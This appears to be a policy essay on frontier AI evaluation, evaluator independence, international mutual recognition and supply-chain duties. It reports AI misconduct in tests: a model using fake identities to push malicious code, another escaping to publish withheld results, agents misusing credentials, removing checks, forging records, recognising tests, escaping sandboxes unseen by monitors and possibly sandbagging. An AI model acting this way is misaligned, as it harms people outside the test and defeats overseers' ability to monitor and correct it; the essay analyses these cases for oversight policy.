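Safeguards can get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier models, and it adjusted what they refuse, according to its own account in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Evaluators should also count blocked harmless requests, because companies have a commercial reason to loosen filters that annoy customers. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the filters are just as robust, and an outside evaluator could check that claim.

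Testers judge a model that works as an agent by what it does over a long task. In late July 2026, AISI tested seven models in a total of 122 runs on two simulated networks, with safety filters off and internet access on. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure a developer to accept it. The developer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

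AISI then replayed the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

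A model can cause harm before its release. OpenAI told one unreleased model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and published them, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such cases to a new aircraft crashing on bystanders during a test flight. Evaluators should therefore ask for logs of internal use and check whether an agent could escape from the test environment. Anthropic already reviews models before its own staff use them widely, and a treaty could make such reviews compulsory.

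Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that it is difficult to learn how capable a model is without testing it in a real-world setting, but that a model with access to the real world can hurt people who never agreed to take part in the test. After its own incident, AISI stopped the relevant work, tightened its limits on internet access and added real-time monitoring.

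### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 1,000 independent tasks and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 1,000 clean results in a row is (1 − p)^1000. The evaluator can then ask how high p could be while still leaving a 5% chance of such a record:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If an agent completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. Statisticians estimate this bound by dividing three by the number of clean trials. A rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 failures in a million similar uses, and a popular agent could reach a million uses quickly. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. To lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, the evaluator would need about three million clean trials.

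The same formula shows how easily a test can miss a real problem. If an agent fails once in 10,000 uses, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 trials will show no failures. The agent would still fail about 100 times in a million uses.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but many test suites contain small variations on a few scenarios. If the 1,000 trials were 20 versions of each of 50 scenarios, and the agent behaved the same way in every version of a scenario, the evaluator would effectively have only 50 independent trials. The upper bound would then be about 6%, or roughly 60,000 failures in a million uses.

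A difference between the test and real use is a more serious problem, because running more trials does not fix it. Suppose 1% of real tasks are of a kind the test omits, and the agent fails at one in ten of those. In a million uses it would fail at 1,000 such tasks, and repeating the original test would never reveal these failures. Real users bring unfamiliar software, longer sessions and contradictory instructions, and some deliberately try to make the agent misbehave.

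Evaluators can also actively search for failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes "auditor" agents that have a large computing budget, change the task, watch how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that were in the way and inventing records to replace lost ones. A search like this can show that a failure exists, but it gives little idea how often customers will meet it, so a regulator needs the random sample as well.

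### Models that recognise tests

Even a large and varied test can give misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. People drive more carefully behind a police car, but the effect of evaluation awareness on models has turned out to be harder to predict.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But OpenAI warned in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that the models might simply have become better at noticing tests. Covert actions rose when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning and fell when they added such remarks, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions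 that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the models recognising that they were being tested.

Safety training does not explain all of this awareness. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as the company trained them to be more capable.

Mythos 5.2 shows why this matters for a release decision. Anthropic tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. The model could solve most of the scenarios only by getting out of the sandbox. It used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This drop may not reflect a real improvement, because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also voiced more suspicion of being tested than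 any other recent Claude model.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema points out that Anthropic did not report how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. A regulator therefore cannot work out what the 3.1% would have been without that awareness. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in replays of the July incident, but AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

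Models can behave worse in a test than in real use even when they often recognise the test, so evaluators cannot correct for awareness by marking every result down. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved at similar moments in anonymised records of real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 24% of real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

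The results depended on the model's guess about the purpose of the test. Models that guessed correctly respected the warning 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen found that merely telling a model it was being evaluated did not significantly change its results, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved them substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models is a small sample. Even so, evaluators clearly have no standard correction to apply.

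Evaluators have mostly learned about this awareness by reading what models write as they reason, and that evidence is getting weaker. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that help monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are fading. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are fading faster than AISI expected. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best was about six minutes, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com. A model that needs to write less can also recognise a test without showing it in its written reasoning.

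AISI also measured how often models could leave a simulated sandbox unnoticed by a monitor that saw only their actions. In the least protected version, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI excluded the runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of all its runs. The 45% therefore measures what the model can do when it tries, and is consistent with the much lower figure in Anthropic's test, which measured how often the model chose to. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

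### What evaluators propose

One response is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on records of real internal work, and OpenAI replays anonymised conversations while another model simulates the software tools' responses. This helps, but a small inconsistency in a simulated response can reveal the test to the model. A setting that convinces one generation of models may also look artificial to the next, so evaluators must repeat this work for each generation.

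Evaluators can also measure the effect of test awareness directly, by running the same scenario while changing what the model believes about the scenario's purpose. If the results vary widely, the regulator should not rely on any single figure. A treaty could require this test, which costs little to run, but it covers only the beliefs that evaluators think to vary. Tools that read a model's internal activity may reveal awareness that the model never puts into words, but Anthropic accepts that its measures of awareness are imperfect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

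Observing a model in real use avoids this problem because there is no test to recognise. But monitors miss some failures, rare ones can take a long time to appear, and when a safeguard blocks an action, nobody sees what the model would have done next. A failure may also hurt somebody before anyone notices it.

Anthropic uses several separate lines of evidence, which is sensible as long as they would not all fail for the same reason. Behavioural tests and monitors that read a model's reasoning both become less reliable if the model picks up signs that it is being tested but does not mention them. Training records and logs of internal use depend less on what the model writes, so evaluators have good reason to insist on seeing them.

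Comparisons between models and high capability scores remain fairly reliable. OpenAI found that models that scored better on the warnings test also tended to behave better in real use, so tests can still rank models and show when a new one is worse, even if the absolute rates are wrong. A high capability score is hard to dismiss once evaluators have ruled out cheating, because a model cannot fake a skill it lacks. A low score is less reliable, since a model might underperform on purpose, for instance to improve its chance of release.

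Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasoned that everything around it was simulated, because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing this.

### Deciding and retesting

When deciding on a model's release, a regulator could allow general release, limit the model to approved users, require better safeguards first or restrict its use inside the company. The rules should also specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. If evaluators cannot tell whether a model scored low because it lacks a skill or because it is unwilling to show it, the cautious course is to assume that it has the skill and judge it on its behaviour and safeguards.

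OpenAI determined that its latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both meet its "critical" threshold for hacking, the level at which it had promised to pause until it had better controls. It released them with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. A capability test cannot show whether those safeguards are good enough, so the case for release depends on the jailbreak and agent tests, whose results are harder to trust.

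An approval also has to lapse when the facts behind it change. A treaty could list the changes that require a retest, and match each one to the tests it affects:

- **Further training**, by the developer or a modifier, can change both skill and willingness, so evaluators should repeat the capability and agent tests.
- **Looser filters or a new group of users** call for new safeguard tests.
- **New tools, longer tasks or less supervision** call for new agent tests, even if the model itself is the same.
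- **A better way of drawing out a model's abilities** calls for a new capability test of models already on sale.
- **A serious failure in real use** calls for an investigation of why the earlier tests missed it.

Developers release models so often that repeating every test for each release could take up all the evaluators' capacity. Choosing tests based on what changed keeps the work manageable, though a full evaluation at fixed intervals would help catch changes that nobody listed. Old evaluation records are also worth reviewing. After its July incident, AISI searched about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations, as Anthropic had done with its own.

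## Appointing evaluators whose results other countries accept

A regulator in Tokyo that receives an American test report has to decide whether to rely on it. The report will not be convincing, however good its methods, if the developer chose the evaluators, limited what they saw and edited what they published.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for independence. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing power. They must be able to run the tests themselves and repeat them. They also need an institution that will last long enough to test later models. For example, a university group that relies on donated computing credits may be free to publish what it likes but unable to test next year's models.

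### Government institutes

Britain's AISI is the best-funded public body that regularly tests frontier models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Its American counterpart has about an eighth as much funding. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American center's predecessor in 2024, and the Associated Press reports that the center now receives about $10 million a year, which would put the British budget near $80 million.

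The American testers have done good work with little money. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how they found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. At first they thought nobody could exploit the flaws. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to impersonate the user on other websites.

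OpenAI gave them early access voluntarily, and AISI relies on similar agreements. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. British officials lost access to Claude Mythos 5.1 as a result, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration reversed this in October after Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied against it. When Bloomberg asked him how long the new arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

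The EU is in a stronger legal position. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents leave doubts about compliance or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access, including to source code, and fine a developer that refuses.

Government testers do not depend on a developer's profits, but they answer to politicians. Trump wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and a British minister may want them to invest in Britain. An institute also has a reason not to offend a developer that can deny it access. Adan and colleagues describe the same pressure on researchers who depend on the industry's computers.

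### Private evaluators

Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have some of the strongest expertise, but developers choose which of them to admit and on what terms. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, describes a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Reuters' sources said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as late as 5 October 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that the sources' description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

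Accreditation could take some of this choice away from developers. An accreditation body checks that a laboratory is competent and impartial, and withdraws its approval if the laboratory no longer meets those requirements. Laboratories that test drinking water or building materials are already accredited under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. For AI, Adan and colleagues use AEF-1, a standard for checking whether evaluators had enough access, time and computing power, controlled their own analysis, and disclosed their methods.

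An accreditor should also test skill directly, for instance by giving applicants a model with a planted fault and seeing who finds it. A regulator could then assign an accredited evaluator to each model and make the developer pay a fixed fee, so that evaluators would not lose their next contract for reporting unfavorable results.

### Staff placed inside companies

Outsiders who test only a finished model cannot see how a company trained it or how staff use it internally. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Otherwise, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports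 that Anthropic's employees can speak to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. METR keeps this work separate even from its own researchers on other Anthropic projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

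Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Banks are legally required to let their examiners stay, while METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November give its four assessors much less. Their tasks differ:

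- **Apollo Research** has a team of six for four months to look for covert misbehaviour.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It sets its own priorities within that run, but had proposed a broader survey.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
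- **Goodfire** will study models' internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, redactions can cover the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can say so.

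These terms make it harder for assessors to learn from a worried employee. If someone outside the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors also can't read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work.

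Evaluators need time as well as access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face break-in had only six days on site. The team had so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' summaries often lacked key details or were wrong.

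A treaty could set minimum terms for such placements. METR has asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Governments could add a maximum delay before publication and require the evaluator to give the regulator an unredacted copy. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. A similar statement would be useful in other evaluators' reports, because a foreign regulator reading a redacted report needs that assurance.

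### Who pays and who chooses

Amodei favours a permanent arrangement modelled on aviation regulation, while Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a permanent body funded by the industry.

An aviation authority is a public body with the legal power to decide whether an airliner can carry passengers and to ground it later if a fault appears. An AI regulator with similar powers would not need a developer's invitation. But aviation also shows the risk of a regulator relying too heavily on company expertise. The US authority let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and in 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegation.

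An industry-funded body could afford the salaries that laboratories pay, at no cost to taxpayers. But companies able to cut its budget could also influence its findings. Governments can separate funding from influence by making the payments compulsory. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, is funded by fees that firms must pay, and the firms do not choose who inspects them. A regulator on Amodei's model could take industry funding, as in Hassabis's model, as long as a public authority set the fees and appointed the evaluators.

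The table compares the main types of evaluator, including an international team, which no treaty has yet created for frontier models.

| Evaluator | Expertise | Independence | Funding | Power to demand access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Strong in Britain, uneven elsewhere | Separate from developers, but answers to ministers | Taxes, or compulsory fees | Strong in the EU; voluntary access in Britain and the US | Its government may keep findings secret |
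| Accredited private evaluator | Often deep, in a few subjects | Weak if the developer picks and pays it | Fees or donations | None, unless national law provides it | Depends on the contract |
| Staff inside a company | Best view of training and internal use | Depends on the company's goodwill | Varies | None; the company sets the terms | Ranges from no veto to company approval |
| International team | Could pool several countries' specialists | Separate from any one government | States' contributions, which they could withhold | Only what a treaty and national laws grant | Whatever member states agree |

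A government institute with legal power is the best choice to lead an evaluation, because it can compel a developer to cooperate and hire private specialists where its own staff lack skills. The developer's staff can supply evidence that the institute cannot gather from outside. An international team would be most useful for checking disputed results.

### The International Network and its joint tests

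Ten public bodies already compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025, when Britain became Network Coordinator. The network cannot make a developer submit a model or make a member accept another's results.

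Its members have published the results of three joint tests. Britain, Singapore and the United States led the first, a small pilot in November 2024 that ran a model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how differences in method affected the results. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, in February 2025, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, published in July 2025, tested agents. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third.

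For part of the third test, Singapore gave two models tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, using simulated tools. Two other models judged whether the agents behaved safely, and people checked those judgements. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent passed about 46% of tasks and the other about 23%. Safeguards were slightly stronger in English overall, but not for both models. The two judge models disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

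The exercise was meant mainly to improve methods, and its most useful results concern why competent laboratories disagree. One cause is that judges score the same behavior differently. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people scored this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some model judges scored it as a pass because the agent had not finished. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

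Translation added errors, because a name changed in the instructions also had to be changed in the simulated tools. In separate hacking tests run by Britain, Australia and the EU, the agents encountered faults in the test environment in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Some of those failures may therefore have been due to the laboratory's software rather than the model's lack of skill.

Test settings also affect results. When testers raised the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are, one model did worse and the other hardly changed. AISI's summary and the full report differ on which model did worse, so one of them is wrong.

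The number of attempts can make a much larger difference. On one set of 79 hacking tasks, the models solved about half of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task each time, and each attempt is independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.3)^10 ≈ 0.97

Two laboratories could test the same model and correctly report success rates of 30% and 97%, if one averaged the model's attempts and the other counted only the best. A report therefore has to state how many attempts the model had and which method the evaluators used.

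Laboratories' results can also differ by chance. The Singapore-led test used 156 tasks for each model in each language. For a pass rate near 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 156), or about 3.9 percentage points. If two laboratories drew separate samples of that size, their results would have to differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. A smaller gap would give regulators little reason to accuse either laboratory of poor work.

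Membership of the network does not prove that an institute can check another's results. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's staff wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but the published records show no Kenyan institute running a model in any of the three. They show no Canadian institute doing so either, so a lack of money does not fully explain the pattern. The records may be incomplete, and either country may have chosen its role. Still, Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automated judges were least reliable. Kenyan experts were well placed to notice mistakes in that language but did not control the scoring.

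The network completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance's advice on stating a test's purpose, recording settings and scoring rules, and drawing out a model's full ability. Members also agree that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation. Mutual recognition requires them to settle which information evaluators should share and how much variation a common report template should allow, but they had settled neither when UK AISI published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

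### A model tested in America and sold abroad

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test or certificate as its own. In a similar arrangement, the EU and the United States already rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, though each still decides which drugs to approve.

Suppose the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU all require frontier models to pass an evaluation, and an American developer wants to sell in all four markets. The four regulators could divide the work by having the American center lead the evaluation and send the other three a report in an agreed format.

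| Part of the evaluation | Do the others accept it? | What stays secret | What they may repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes, for the exact version tested | The most hazardous questions and answers | A sample, on the developer's machines |
| Safeguards | Only for a product with the same filters | Working ways past the filters, which only regulators' testers share | Everything, in their own languages |
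| Behaviour as an agent | As evidence alongside local tests | Personal data and security details in the logs | Their own scenarios |
| Training and internal use | Yes, if inspectors had full access | Source code, training data and model design | Questions to the inspectors, then a joint visit |
| Decision on release | No | Any part of the reasons that would help an attacker | Each regulator decides for its own market |

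Recognizing each other's evaluations would save the most work on capability tests, which are expensive and need a model without its safeguards. Japan would still want safeguard tests in Japanese, because the network found no consistent pattern across languages. The EU should keep its power to run a full evaluation, but use it only when a report has a serious gap. Otherwise recognition would save nothing, because the developer would still face four complete evaluations.

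Secrecy needs clear limits too. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, with "selective disclosure" for material such as dangerous biological data and working jailbreaks. Commercial secrets are harder to handle, because the same detail about training may help a rival and explain a risk. Cleared staff from the other regulators could read such details in the United States without taking copies.

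Results will sometimes conflict. Suppose the treaty restricts any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. The American center reports 40%, and Japan's institute gets 55% on a separate sample of 156 tasks. The gap is larger than chance would normally explain. The two institutes should first confirm that they tested the same version of the model with the same tools, budget and number of attempts, and then read each other's transcripts. If they still disagree, a third institute, from neither country, should run both versions of the test.

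That institute should decide which measurement is sound, and each government should decide what to do about it. Japan could restrict the model at home while it waited. If one country decided for everyone, a lenient American center could open every market, or a Japanese regulator could stop sales worldwide. With separate decisions, however, a developer might have to offer different versions of its product.

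Recognition also has to keep working during a dispute like the one over AISI's access. If the US government stopped a developer from showing a model to British testers, Britain would have to take the American report on trust. A treaty should therefore let other countries refuse a result when the home government blocks the agreed checks.

### If China refuses outside access

China is not a member of the network, and it would probably not let foreigners examine the weights of its best unreleased models. The United States would not accept a treaty that demanded this either. It briefly kept its newest models from Britain, a close ally, and Anthropic does not show its models' architecture even to METR.

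Evaluators can learn a good deal about a model without holding its weights. Several leading Chinese companies do publish their models' weights, so foreign institutes can test those models themselves. But they can do this only after release, and they can't test models that a company keeps for internal use.

Chinese and foreign institutes could also test the same open-weight model and compare results, as the network's members have done. Closely matching results would show that the Chinese institute was competent, but not that it would report honestly on a secret model.

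For unreleased models, foreign evaluators could send tests for Chinese staff to run, or question a model through a supervised connection while the weights stayed in China. They could not be sure that the company had connected the right model or left its abilities intact, so they would also need technical ways to verify this. Sending tests is also risky for the sender, because a good hacking test can reveal what its author knows about breaking into networks.

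Recognition between China and the other parties should therefore begin with published models and tests that reveal little. Each side would continue to do its own evaluations for everything else. This is much less recognition than Britain or Japan could expect from the United States, but it would give the institutes some record for judging each other's work.

### Regulating the evaluators

An evaluator can cause the harm it is testing for. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test in which AISI had chosen to leave safety filters off and internet access on. A rule that put security duties only on developers would not have covered AISI's choice. Anthropic's own incidents also stemmed from the test setup, which an outside partner had misconfigured.

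Around 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want containment rules to apply to organisations that test models capable of hacking, as well as to those that build them. Their October letter, described in Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), says such models should at first have no connection to outside networks. It also proposes an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents.

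A complete ban on internet access would make some tests less realistic, so regulators could allow exceptions. Before each such test, the evaluator would have to explain why a simulation was not enough, get written permission, and have a second engineer check what the agent could reach. Someone with the power to stop the test would watch it live. The evaluator would also have to secure its dangerous tasks, working jailbreaks and models without safeguards, because these would attract spies and thieves.

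These duties should apply to government institutes as well as private firms. AISI investigated its own incident, and Anthropic assessed its own model's conduct. Both published useful findings, but each had a reputation to protect. In a future case, an institute from another country could lead the inquiry, and the treaty's other members could stop accepting new results from the evaluator until the evaluator had fixed the fault.

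## Dividing duties among developers, deployers and users

Even after evaluators have tested a model thoroughly, other companies may change it and will decide what work to give it, so a treaty needs to divide duties along the whole supply chain. People use "downstream accountability" to mean two things. Sometimes they mean that developers should answer to the companies and people who rely on their models, for example by warning them about known faults. At other times they mean that modifiers, deployers and end users should answer for their own conduct, such as removing a safeguard or letting an agent spend money unsupervised. A treaty needs both, because a hospital can't guard against a fault nobody has told it about, and the developer can't supervise everything the hospital does with the model.

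### Who should carry a duty

Drafters deciding who should bear a duty can ask who controls the risk, who has information about it, and who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. These may be different parties.

Suppose an AI purchasing agent sometimes pays the same invoice twice. If 5,000 deployers each spent 20 hours looking for the fault, that would take 100,000 hours in total. The developer might find it in 500 hours and could fix it for everyone, so the developer should have to test for it. But only the deployer controls its bank account and knows how much it can afford to lose. It can set a spending limit in minutes, so it should have to do that. The developer should also have to tell deployers what it learns, because they need the information to choose a sensible limit.

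Existing law often holds the wrong party responsible. According to Data Protection Report's *UK government's response to AI White Paper consultation* (2024), the British government acknowledged in 2024 that the law commonly makes the last actor in the chain liable, usually whoever is using the technology. The companies that create the technology can do the most to reduce its risks, but they may then have little incentive to do so.

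The Dumfries House Principles ask developers and deployers to share "proportionate responsibility" for foreseeable harms. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that brings together leaders from Europe and America, published the ten principles after confidential talks with companies, government and academia, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). A drafter would have to settle several questions before turning the principle of shared responsibility into a rule.

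The sentence does not say what responsibility should be proportionate to. If it followed revenue, a rich developer would answer for a deployer's recklessness. Control and information are better measures, because they reflect what each company could have done. The meaning of "foreseeable" is also unclear. If a developer answered only for harms it had actually foreseen, it could reduce its responsibility by testing less, so the standard should be what a competent evaluation would have found. The sentence also leaves out end users and people who modify a system. In IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, calls for clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning.

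### How the EU divides duties

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the products that contain them, which it calls AI systems. A developer is responsible for its model. A company that builds the model into a product and sells it is responsible for the system, and a business that uses the product at work has the duties of a "deployer". The usual meaning of "deployer" is broader and also covers the company selling the product.

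These duties take effect in stages. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which had been due to apply that August, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model and inform companies that build on it | Developers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
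| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Developers of models with systemic risk | The same dates |
| Help staff to understand AI | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Suppliers of systems that interact with people | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Meet the high-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | Suppliers and deployers | From 2 December 2027 |
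| Meet the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Suppliers and deployers | From 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission has been able to fine developers under the EU's rules for AI models since August 2026. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must tell companies that build on its model about the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications and training data, and give them instructions for integrating it. It must provide this information without being asked and keep it up to date. This is meant to help the companies understand what the model can and cannot do. However, the Commission's list does not mention test failures or past incidents, which a company would particularly want to know about before giving an AI agent access to its bank account.

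The July amendment fills part of this gap for high-risk systems. If a company turns another supplier's AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier will have to share its technical documentation, known limitations and "failure modes", and give enough access for testing. Authorities will be able to fine a supplier that refuses. A supplier can avoid this duty, however, by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. When a company builds a high-risk system on someone else's model, the two must agree in writing what information and help the model's developer will provide.

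Article 26 of the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and assign its oversight to people with the training and authority to intervene. They must keep the system's automatic records for at least six months. If they find a serious incident, they must immediately tell the supplier, and then the authorities. A business using AI for anything else has far lighter duties. It must support its staff's understanding of AI, but since July it has not had to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

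One of the Act's newest rules divides responsibility more carefully. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A supplier breaks the ban if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably and repeatably does so without significant technical modification and the supplier has not taken reasonable precautions. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose, so an accidental result does not count. The supplier must anticipate ordinary misuse, including attempts to get round its safeguards, but not every skilled modification. A treaty could divide responsibility for hacking tools in the same way.

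### When a modifier takes on a developer's duties

The Act does not specify how much a company must change a model before it becomes responsible for the result. Under Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025), a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

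Very few modifiers come close. Take the earlier example of a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens with 9.6 × 10^25 operations. If a company trained it further on a billion tokens of business records, the modification would use:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^21 operations

This is one 40,000th of the computing power used in the original training. To reach a third, the company would need about 13 trillion tokens.

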